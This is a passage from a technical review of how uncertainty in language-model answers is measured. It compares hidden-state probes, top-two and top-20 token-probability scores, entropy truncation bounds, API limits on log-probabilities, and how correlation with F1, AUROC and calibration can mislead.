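The three features also let the model abstain selectively. When it answered only questions for which the classifier put its chance of being right at 60% or more, it answered 53% of them and its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. By these figures, the rule withheld about 74% of the wrong answers, but about 40% of the answers it withheld were right. Patel and colleagues compared this only with adding an "I don't know" option, which the model chose for 9% of the questions and which raised accuracy to 64%. They didn't test abstention based on entropy, which might have worked just as well.

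### A score that needs no labels

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used published word lists instead of labelled answers. Some of the words express doubt, such as "unclear" and "contradictory", and others express certainty. For each word, they estimated the direction in the hidden state that would make the model more likely to produce that word. They then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one axis for each of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt.

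Their score measures how far the hidden state points towards doubt at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and they multiply it by the mean token entropy over the reasoning. They tested it on three reasoning models and four question sets. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and token count alone had an AUROC of 0.686, so they also compared answers only with others of similar length. The table shows the AUROC from that comparison.

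| Model | Mean token entropy | Hidden-state score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

With length controlled for, multiplying the hidden-state score by entropy beat using either alone on every model, so the hidden state and the token probabilities each contributed something. Neither was consistently better than the other. Without that control, multiplying by entropy lowered the AUROC on Magistral from 0.685 for the hidden-state score alone to 0.657.

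The score reflects more than hedging in the written reasoning. Counting the same doubt words in the text gave an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 after controlling for length. On Gemma 4, the product worked as well on reasoning without any of those words as on the full set.

This method removes the need for labels, one objection to probes, but it still requires access to the model's weights and hidden states. Someone who receives only text and a few token probabilities can't use it.

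### What a trained probe learns

The main objection to probes is that a trained probe may not work on new kinds of question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models, each with a probe at its last layer, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probes' estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training set.

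Yax and colleagues also compared the estimates with how concentrated each model's answers were, which complicates this apparent success. Their measure, output consistency, is $1 - H/\ln M$, where $H$ is the entropy over a question's $M$ options. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score has the same form. Suppose a model gives one of four options probability 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

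On medical questions from different specialties than the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic questions that closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

The researchers tested the probes on other datasets to check whether similarity to the training data was the reason. The confidence of probes trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

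This greatly weakens the practical case for probes. Near the training data, a probe can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Further away, it mostly estimates how concentrated the answer distribution is, which anyone with the token probabilities can calculate directly. A probe in the middle of the network also kept tracking consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

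Yax and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, so probes might transfer better elsewhere. Patel and colleagues found some evidence of transfer between similar tasks when they applied a classifier trained on MMLU to another multiple-choice test without retraining it. Braun and colleagues report that their label-free score transfers more reliably than methods trained on labelled answers.

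### Where confident errors come from

Training text contains mistakes, so a model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues argue that both may produce the same internal signal. If a model learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia in the same way it learned that Paris is the capital of France, its hidden states may contain no sign that the first is wrong. Reading an earlier layer would not help, because no layer would contain information about which statement is true.

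Other confident errors may be detectable in the model's hidden state. Liang and colleagues give the example of a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. In their larger experiment, they repeated the test using only the questions where the model's token probabilities were highest. Predictions became less accurate at every observation point, but for open questions, the hidden state improved them most in this group.

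A probe can catch a confident error only if the model's hidden state differs from the one it has when it is equally confident and right. When the model has learned something false, catching the error requires a source outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

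## What top-two and top-T measures leave out

Someone who uses a commercial model through its API can't read its hidden states and sees at most the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. The limit is usually 20 tokens, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and some scores use only the top two. Such a score can lose information through truncation, because the list omits lower-ranked tokens, or through the choice of summary, because the formula ignores something in the list.

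### Two distributions with the same top two

Distribution A gives its most likely token a probability of 0.50, the next 0.30, and 200 others 0.001 each. Distribution B gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two margin | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Renormalized top-two entropy (nats) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Full token entropy (nats) | 2.09 | 1.03 |

Renormalizing means rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375. Any measure based only on the top two probabilities gives A and B the same value, although A has twice the entropy.

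The missing part can be calculated exactly. Call the $T$ most likely tokens the head, the others the tail, and the tail's total probability $\varepsilon$. A tail token with probability $p_i$ has a share $r_i = p_i/\varepsilon$ of the tail, so $\ln p_i = \ln \varepsilon + \ln r_i$, and the tail contributes

$$-\sum_{i \in \text{tail}} p_i \ln p_i = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon + \varepsilon H_{\text{tail}}$$

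to the entropy. The head contributes the same expression with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Adding the two gives

$$H = h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\,H_{\text{head}} + \varepsilon\,H_{\text{tail}}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of the choice between head and tail, and $H_{\text{head}}$ is the renormalized top-T entropy. For A, with $T = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the three terms are 0.500, 0.8 × 0.662 = 0.529 and 0.2 × 5.298 = 1.060, for a total of 2.089. B has the same first two terms, but its tail is a single token, so the third term is zero and the total is 1.030.

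Leaving out the tail is sometimes harmless. If the tokens in A and B are complete answers and the probabilities are calibrated, the greedy answer has a 50% chance of being right in both cases. The tail affects how many alternatives the probability is spread over, which may or may not help to predict errors.

### Handling the missing probability

Renormalizing also hides how much probability lies outside the top two tokens. Suppose distribution C gives its top two tokens 0.05 and 0.03 and spreads the other 0.92 over thousands of tokens. Renormalizing the top two again gives 0.625 and 0.375, so the entropy is still 0.66. The logit gap between them is also the same in all three distributions, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(5/3) = 0.51. The top-two margin, however, falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

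In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) add up $-p \log p$ (in bits) over the top T tokens without rescaling the probabilities, then average the result over the answer. With only two tokens, this sum is 0.71 nats for A and B but 0.25 for C, so C gets the lowest uncertainty score even though it is the least certain distribution. A larger T makes this problem rarer but doesn't remove it. If each of the top ten tokens has a probability of 0.01, the sum is 0.46 nats, while the renormalized entropy is 2.30, the highest value possible for ten tokens.

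The missing probability is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), which compares two versions of a model during reinforcement learning, describes two ways to use it. One treats it as a single extra token, and the other spreads it evenly over all the unlisted tokens. For A, the first gives an entropy of 1.03 nats, and the second gives 3.41 nats with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The true value must lie between them. A user who saw a range this wide would know that the top two tokens are not enough, and *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports such a range with each of its truncated estimates.

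Self-certainty has a different problem, which is that its top-T form gives equal weight to the surprisals of the T most likely tokens when it averages them. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so suppose that every token below the third most likely in B has a probability of one in a billion.

| T | Self-certainty of A | Self-certainty of B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | tie |
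| 3 | 2.93 | 1.17 | A |
| 4 | 3.93 | 6.06 | B |
| 20 | 6.31 | 17.79 | B |

Going from three tokens to four reverses the order. The choice of T affects how accurate an entropy estimate is, but in self-certainty it changes the quantity being measured. Self-certainty over the top 5 tokens is therefore a different quantity from self-certainty over the top 20, even if two papers use the same name for both.

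### How much probability the top 20 hold

The 20 most likely tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, as Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) measured for 12 models in *HALT*. They also trained a small network to detect whether an answer contains a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) from its top-T log-probabilities, taken in order. The last column gives the network's F1 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Here F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes (hallucination or no hallucination), and does not measure word overlap.

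| T | Probability held by the top T, 12 models | F1 of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 0.593 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.658 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 0.661 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.670 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the ten most likely tokens, which is consistent with other measurements. Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001 across 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* reports a mean probability of 0.00022 outside the top 20 for Qwen3-4B.

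Even when the average is high, the list can miss a lot at some positions. The best evidence on this comes from *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). To compute their Entropy Area Score, the researchers prompt a model for its final answer at every point in its reasoning, measure the entropy each time and add up the results. They calculated the largest error that using only the top 20 tokens could cause.

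| Positions | Probability held by the top 20 | Largest possible error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.87% | 0.031 |
| 90th percentile | 99.85% | 0.040 |
| 95th percentile | 99.52% | 0.12 |
| 99th percentile | 97.54% | 0.56 |

The average entropy was about 0.66 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). The possible error is under 5% of that on average, but at the 99th percentile it is 0.56 bits, nearly as large as the average entropy. The 0.56 is an upper limit that assumes the missing 2.46% of probability is spread evenly over about 150,000 tokens. If 200 tokens shared it evenly, the error would be 0.32 bits.

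### A bound on the error

Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, prove a general limit for renormalized entropy. Subtracting $H_{\text{head}}$ from the exact split gives

$$H - H_{\text{head}} = h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,(H_{\text{tail}} - H_{\text{head}}) \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \ln |V|$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The inequality holds because the tail's entropy can't exceed $\ln |V|$ and the head's can't be negative.

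In their data, which came from solutions to competition mathematics problems, the top 20 tokens missed up to about 5% of the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the second term is then about 0.6 nats, the figure they quote, and $h(0.05)$ adds another 0.2. They concede that 0.6 is larger than most of the entropy differences they want to detect, so the bound doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In the HALT measurements, the model with the lowest coverage also missed about 5% on average.

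If the list contains the T most likely tokens, the renormalized entropy is always too low, by at least $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. For A, that minimum is 0.22 nats, and the actual shortfall is 1.43. Meng and colleagues show that the renormalized entropy is never too high when $\varepsilon \le 1/T$, but warn that it could be too high for larger $\varepsilon$. Their example is a nearly flat head with one high-probability token in the tail, which can't occur with such a list because a token more probable than those in the head would belong in the head.

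The right-hand side of the bound is concave in $\varepsilon$, so its value at the average missing probability also bounds the average error. High average coverage therefore makes a score such as mean token entropy fairly safe, but it does not give the same protection to a score that depends on the single most uncertain position.

Suppose that in a 100-token answer, the 20 most likely candidates hold 99.9% of the probability at 99 positions and 60% at the other one. Their average share is still 99.5%. If the 20 candidates at that one position are equally likely, and 400 others share the remaining 40% equally, the renormalized entropy is 3.0 nats and the true entropy is 4.9. This error changes the answer's mean entropy by only 0.02 nats. A score based on the most uncertain token might not suffer much either, because 3.0 nats is the maximum for 20 candidates and would still stand out. Truncation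 would mainly prevent the score from distinguishing very uncertain positions from extremely uncertain ones.

A high correlation between top-T and exact entropy gives almost no information about how well top-T entropy ranks the most uncertain cases, which a warning system most needs to rank. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 and exact entropy. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.9999 with only ten tokens, across mathematics, reasoning and coding. However, a measure could put the most uncertain 1% of cases in random order and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.999999 if it ranked the rest correctly.

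Tests against correctness are more informative, and they also support using short lists. Moslonka and colleagues found that the AUROC for one model on TriviaQA levelled off at about eight to ten tokens. In *Entropy Sentinel*, cutting the list to the top 20 typically changed AUROC by about 0.002.

### Problems that a longer list would not fix

Some failures remain even with the full distribution. Interchangeable tokens such as "big" and "large" can split the probability, as two phrasings of an answer can, and bring the margin close to zero. *UT-ACA* gives this as the reason for not relying on the margin alone. Several good answers can have the same effect, as in the president question that Ma and colleagues put to Llama 2. An API's list usually includes the tokens' text, so a program could merge obvious variants, but the usual formulas don't use the text. Moslonka and colleagues warn that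 uncertainty over style can trigger false alarms, especially near the beginning of an answer.

The opposite error occurs when different answers begin with the same token. Suppose a model is asked to name the second US president and is about equally likely to answer John Adams or John Quincy Adams. It gives "John" a probability of 0.97 and one other token 0.03, then splits evenly between "Adams" and "Quincy" at the next position. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score would be 0.97, which indicates near certainty. A score that included the second token would reflect the uncertainty between the two names.

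When more tokens are included, the average can again hide a doubtful one. Names and technical terms often take several tokens, and once a model has written the beginning, the rest is easy to predict. For example, the first token of a five-token surname might have a probability of 0.40, with a rival at 0.35, which gives a margin of 0.05. If the other four tokens have margins of 0.99, the mean margin is 0.80. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.80 and a rival at 0.05 has a margin of 0.75. The surname is therefore ranked as the safer answer, even though another first token was almost as probable.

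One remedy is to give more weight to the uncertain positions. The classifiers in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) predicted correctness more accurately when they used features from high-uncertainty tokens. The HALT detector averages its internal signals over the 15% of positions where they are strongest, and averaging over all positions instead lowered its F1 by 1.8 points. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) uses only the highest entropy peaks in a model's reasoning, which had a correlation of −0.55 with the share of 32 attempts that solved each problem. Without the same figure for average entropy, we can't tell whether peaks work better.

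Temperature is another source of confusion. Moslonka and colleagues note that the OpenAI API and vLLM, a common program for running models, report probabilities from before the temperature is applied. Scalena and colleagues apply the temperature first and then compute the entropy. The two procedures can order positions differently:

| Distribution | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 0.5 |
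|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.90, 1,000 tokens at 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
| Two tokens at 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which nearly eliminates a long tail but keeps two close top probabilities close. A threshold chosen with scaled probabilities may therefore fail with unscaled ones, and vice versa. Moslonka and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed their AUROC by less than one point, but they computed their scores from unscaled probabilities at both temperatures, so the change could affect only the text of the answers.

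### How much depends on the choice of summary

To separate the effect of truncation from that of the summary formula, one has to change either T or the formula and keep the other fixed. Bouchard and colleagues come close to changing only the formula in their study of computer code. Five models from OpenAI and Google wrote programs for 1,711 problems, and the study counted a program as right if it passed its tests or, for SQL database queries, returned the same output as the reference. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five models. Negentropy is 1 minus the renormalized top-T entropy divided by $\ln T$, so higher values mean more confidence.

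| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean top-two margin | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.596 |
| Mean top-T negentropy | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.615 |
| Minimum top-T negentropy | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.752 | 0.641 | 0.644 |

Replacing the margin with an entropy over more candidates raised AUROC by 0.013 on average. Then taking the entropy at the worst position instead of the mean over positions raised it by another 0.062. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the mean margin had an AUROC of 0.554, close to guessing, while the minimum negentropy reached 0.770. Programs contain many predictable tokens, such as brackets and repeated variable names, and in a mean these probably outweigh the few tokens that decide whether the code works.

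The minimum negentropy was the best score from a single answer's token probabilities in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. It depends on the position where truncation is likely to cause the largest errors, so its success suggests that these errors rarely make the ranking much worse, at least for code. However, Bouchard and colleagues had no full distributions to compare it with.

Moslonka and colleagues compared two scores computed from the same 15 probabilities per position. The first is the average entropy described above. The second uses a weight for each rank, learned from labelled TriviaQA answers, and adds each rank's highest contribution anywhere in the answer. The learned score raised the average AUROC across four models from 0.774 to 0.843 on TriviaQA and from 0.653 to 0.693 on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions it was not trained on. Some of the gain comes from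 the labels, but none comes from using more tokens per position.

HALT reports a similar pattern, with a larger apparent effect. A logistic regression on summary statistics of the top-20 log-probabilities had an F1 of 0.430, while a network that processed them in order reached 0.670. Cutting the network's list from 20 tokens to 5 lowered its F1 by only 0.035. F1 exaggerates the network's advantage because it depends on a threshold, and several simple scores ended up classifying nearly every answer the same way. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.707 for the network and 0.663 for the mean entropy of the alternatives to the chosen token. Including the chosen token in the entropy reduced the AUROC to 0.370, worse than guessing, so this small change to the formula made far more difference than the choice between the simple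 score and the network.

Shapiro and colleagues computed these scores by feeding existing answers, many by other writers or models, through Llama and recording the probabilities it gave to each token. The scores therefore measure how well Llama predicted those answers, which may differ from its uncertainty about its own answers.

The network also seems to use ranks that barely affect entropy. By one measure of influence, the log-probabilities at ranks 15, 4 and 17 affected its output more than the chosen token's log-probability did. This measure multiplies each input by the network's sensitivity to it, so it may overstate the influence of low ranks, whose log-probabilities are large negative numbers. If the finding holds, a token with almost no probability can still be informative, and a top-20 list could miss useful signal even if it holds 99% of the probability. Shapiro and colleagues did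 not train their network on longer lists, so we don't know whether those would help.

Meng and colleagues tested scores for a different purpose, to find which hints help a small model solve mathematics problems. They measured how much each hint reduced the model's uncertainty about its first 50 tokens. The drop in top-20 entropy had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the hint's actual effect on accuracy, compared with 0.53 for perplexity and 0.41 for the probability of the most likely token. All three scores came from the same truncated output. But the published formulas for perplexity and the probability of the most likely token are identical, since both average the log-probability of the most likely token, so at least one description must be wrong. The comparison is weak evidence for entropy until someone resolves this discrepancy.

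*UT-ACA* contains the worst result for simple scores. Its researchers labelled each token in a Llama model's summaries of invented biographies as certain or uncertain, and tried two untrained rules:

| Method | Accuracy | Uncertain tokens found | Certain tokens recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two logits | 55.5% | 48.1% | 60.9% |
| Spread of the top ten logits | 57.4% | 35.7% | 73.2% |
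| Full detector | 83.4% | 89.7% | 81.3% |

The figures for the two rules imply that about 42% of the tokens were uncertain. Calling every token certain would therefore have been right about 58% of the time, more often than either rule was. Using ten logits instead of two hardly helped.

Part of the failure comes from the labels, which count a token as uncertain when the model states that it lacks the information. The researchers note that models often write such phrases with large logit gaps. In that case the gap correctly indicates that the model is sure of its next word. The full detector does better mainly because it reads the hidden state. Without the logit gap, it was still 80.1% accurate, so the gap added a useful 3.4 points.

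### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole distribution, although vLLM returned only 20 tokens per position in the set-up used by Meng and colleagues. Commercial APIs are more restrictive, and users' posts on developer forums give a rough idea of their limits. OpenAI's limit is 20 tokens per position, and a post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for that many from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's reasoning models return no token probabilities. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been true since o1-preview, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message confirming it for models in the GPT-5 series.

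Some models don't return log-probabilities, or return them only under certain settings. A user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that these two models return log-probabilities when reasoning is switched off, but that the list comes back empty if the request also demands output in a fixed format. A program therefore can't get a label in a fixed format and a confidence score from the same request. Among Google's models, J_Kvt found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return log-probabilities, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

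Some APIs still provided token probabilities in the second half of 2026. *Beyond Parallel Blindness*, published that August, reports one set of measurements taken through an API that returned the top 20. The probabilities an API returns may be incomplete, however. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* asserts, without evidence, that OpenAI masks the probability of a sampled token that falls outside the top 20. If so, perplexity would be unreliable for sampled answers that contain such tokens, to which the model assigned a low probability.

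## What correlation with F1 shows about confidence

Papers often summarize an uncertainty score by its correlation with F1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, report this correlation for three base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models answered factual questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The researchers calculated the token entropy at the first token of each answer and divided it by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this normalized entropy and F1.

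| Model | Base, without passage | Base, with passage | Instruction-tuned, without passage | Instruction-tuned, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.33 |

Every correlation is negative and statistically significant, so answers with lower entropy tended to have higher F1. But the tendency is loose. In a sample of 3,000 right and 3,000 wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, normalized entropy averaged 0.29 for the right answers and 0.36 for the wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Huang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correlation is stronger when the model is given the passage, but this holds for five models and not for the base version of Mistral 7B.

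These correlations don't show how likely an answer with a particular entropy is to be right. The sample can't show this either, because the researchers chose the answers so that exactly half were wrong. Their own method raises the probability of words from the passage more when entropy is high. Because the correlation doesn't establish a precise quantitative relationship, as they acknowledge, they had to multiply the entropy by 2 for base models and by 4 for instruction-tuned ones.

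### Perfect correlation with bad numbers

Suppose a model gives five answers with the F1 values below. Score A assigns the answers confidences between 0.95 and 0.99, and score B assigns every answer 0.50.

| F1 | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| **Mean: 0.50** | **0.97** | **0.50** |

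Score A has a correlation of exactly 1 with F1, but it averages 0.97 while the mean F1 is 0.50. Anyone who read the scores as expected F1 would be far too optimistic. Score B has the right average but is the same for every answer, so it can't rank them. Its correlation with F1 is undefined, and its AUROC is 0.5.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the Brier score as its main metric because it combines calibration and discrimination. When F1 replaces the usual right-or-wrong outcome, the average squared error is 0.336 for score A and 0.125 for score B. Lower error is better, so score B ranks above score A even though it gives every answer the same value.

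Score A is easy to correct, though. Subtracting 0.95 from each of its five values and multiplying by 25 gives the five F1 values. No formula could do this for score B, because score B has only one value.

The same conflict appears in real data. In one set of results from Ou and colleagues, perplexity had a higher AUROC than sequence probability (0.71 against 0.68) but also a higher calibration error (0.74 against 0.52). Perplexity isn't a probability, so its calibration error depends partly on how one converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.

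### What temperature scaling can repair

The usual fix is temperature scaling. Researchers divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before softmax, and they choose $\tau$ using labelled questions that aren't in the final test. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, uses the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error on 1,000 factual questions.

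If a model chooses between two options and their logits differ by $g$, its confidence in the favourite is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}$$

For gaps of 2 and 4, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.98 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.73 and 0.88 at $\tau = 2$. The larger gap gives the higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature can't change AUROC. *Pinocchio* (2026) gives an example with a model trained to estimate whether an answer is right. The estimate is read from the probabilities of two tokens. A temperature of 1.34 reduced the model's calibration error from 0.023 to 0.019 and left its AUROC unchanged.

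*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats this as a general rule, but with more than two options, changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher top probability. Suppose one question has options with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while another has one option at 0.48 and 52 options at 0.01 each. The first question has the higher top probability, but lowering the temperature to $\tau = 0.5$ changes the top probabilities to 0.55 and 0.98, which reverses the order.

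Fitting a curve to the finished score avoids this. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. If a wrong answer has a score of 0.95 and a right one 0.90, a rising curve can change both numbers, but the wrong answer still scores higher. Isotonic regression may tie the two by putting them on the same step, but it can't reverse their order.

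Adjusting the temperature can substantially improve the ranking when the score comes from sampled answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question and computed their semantic entropy. They fitted one temperature for each model and question set. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B's greedy answer is right.

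| Question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most likely, so the greedy answers stayed the same. The sampled answers did change, and this changed the information in the score. Most of the gain on the first two question sets came from lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the value Kuhn and colleagues had already recommended.

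In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), temperature scaling corrected the overall calibration of every version of a model called Laya, but a model that is well calibrated overall may still have larger errors on particular kinds of question. Jev, another system in the same tests, had a calibration error of 0.020 overall, while the median across scenarios was 0.039 and the worst was 0.077. Some of that difference is probably noise, since a scenario could have as few as 30 questions.

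### F1 is not the chance of being right

Even a score that predicted F1 perfectly would not give the probability that an answer is right. Take a question with the reference answer "Barack Obama" and these two answers:

| Answer | Right? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Hussein Obama was the 44th president | yes | 2/6 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| Michelle Obama | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

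The calculation follows the SQuAD rules, which remove "the". If a model gave a confidence of 0.50 to each of a hundred answers like the first, or a hundred like the second, its confidence would match the mean F1 exactly, even though every answer would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

Small changes to the F1 rules can even give the wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines F1 without removing articles such as "the". Under this definition, the correct answer has seven words and an F1 of 0.44, while the wrong answer, "Michelle Obama", still gets 0.50.

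Wan and colleagues compared F1 with the verdicts of a judging model on 1,176 answers and found errors in both directions:

| Reference | Model's answer | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | Second | yes | 0.00 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0.00 |
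| 2732 | 2,732 | yes | 0.00 |

The last row seems to come from how their program handles punctuation. Deleting the comma would make the two numbers identical, so the program may have replaced the comma with a space instead.

These errors can push a correlation in either direction. If a model is confident that a date is June 16 but unsure of the year, an F1 of 0.67 gives credit for the part it got right. But a confident, correct answer of "Trojans" counts as a confident failure. The correlation can also be too high if F1 and the uncertainty score both depend on the length of the answer.

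### Ties, rare errors and cut-offs

Short answers often have an F1 of exactly 0 or 1, and some scoring rules make these scores more common. *BOS Summary* describes one such rule for QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation. If at least half of the references mark a question as unanswerable, the model gets credit only if it abstains.

Spearman correlation gives tied values the same average rank, and this limits how high it can go. Suppose every F1 is 0 or 1, a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the confidence score has no ties. In a large sample, the correlation between confidence and F1 is

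$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(\text{AUROC} - 0.5\right)$$

The first factor depends only on how many answers are right. The second is the difference between the average ranks of right and wrong answers, divided by the number of answers.

| Share of right answers | Correlation with perfect ranking | Correlation when AUROC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
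| 99% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

A model that is right 95% of the time can't have a correlation above 0.38, even if its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If its correlation is 0.23, its confidence separates them as well as that of a model that is right half the time and has a correlation of 0.52. Comparing the two correlations would make the more accurate model's confidence look much less useful.

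This also gives a rough way to interpret the correlations from Huang, Zhang and colleagues. If half the answers had an F1 of 1 and the rest had 0, a correlation of −0.53 would mean an AUROC of 0.81, and −0.22 would mean 0.63. With the passage, the correlation for Llama 2 7B goes from −0.43 to −0.53, but the model presumably gets fewer questions right without the passage. If it got only 21% right, the same AUROC of 0.81 would produce a correlation of −0.43. So the passage might have changed the number of right answers without making entropy better at identifying wrong ones.

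Rare errors also make every estimate less certain. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.97 to 819 answers in Portuguese, and 6 of them were wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 1.6%. It would take many thousands of answers to tell whether a change to the score had reduced the errors at this level.

AUROC is less sensitive to the share of right answers, but it needs an F1 cut-off for counting an answer as right. The invented example used earlier to explain AUROC had five answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and F1 values of 1.00, 0.80, 0.00, 0.67 and 0.20, respectively.

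| F1 needed to count as right | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.00 |

As the F1 cut-off for counting an answer as right rises, the same score goes from doing no better than guessing to separating right answers from wrong ones perfectly, while its Spearman correlation with F1 stays at 0.70. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found a similar effect with GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, using ROUGE instead of F1. The negative logarithm of the sequence probability looked worse than the other uncertainty measures when the cut-off was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. The researchers see no principled way to choose the cut-off.

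### Pearson and Spearman

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so its value depends on the scale of the score. Suppose five answers have mean log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.8 and −3.0, with F1 values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The same information can appear in three forms:

| Form of the score | Pearson (sign ignored) | Spearman (sign ignored) |
|---|---|---|
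| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.84 | 1.00 |
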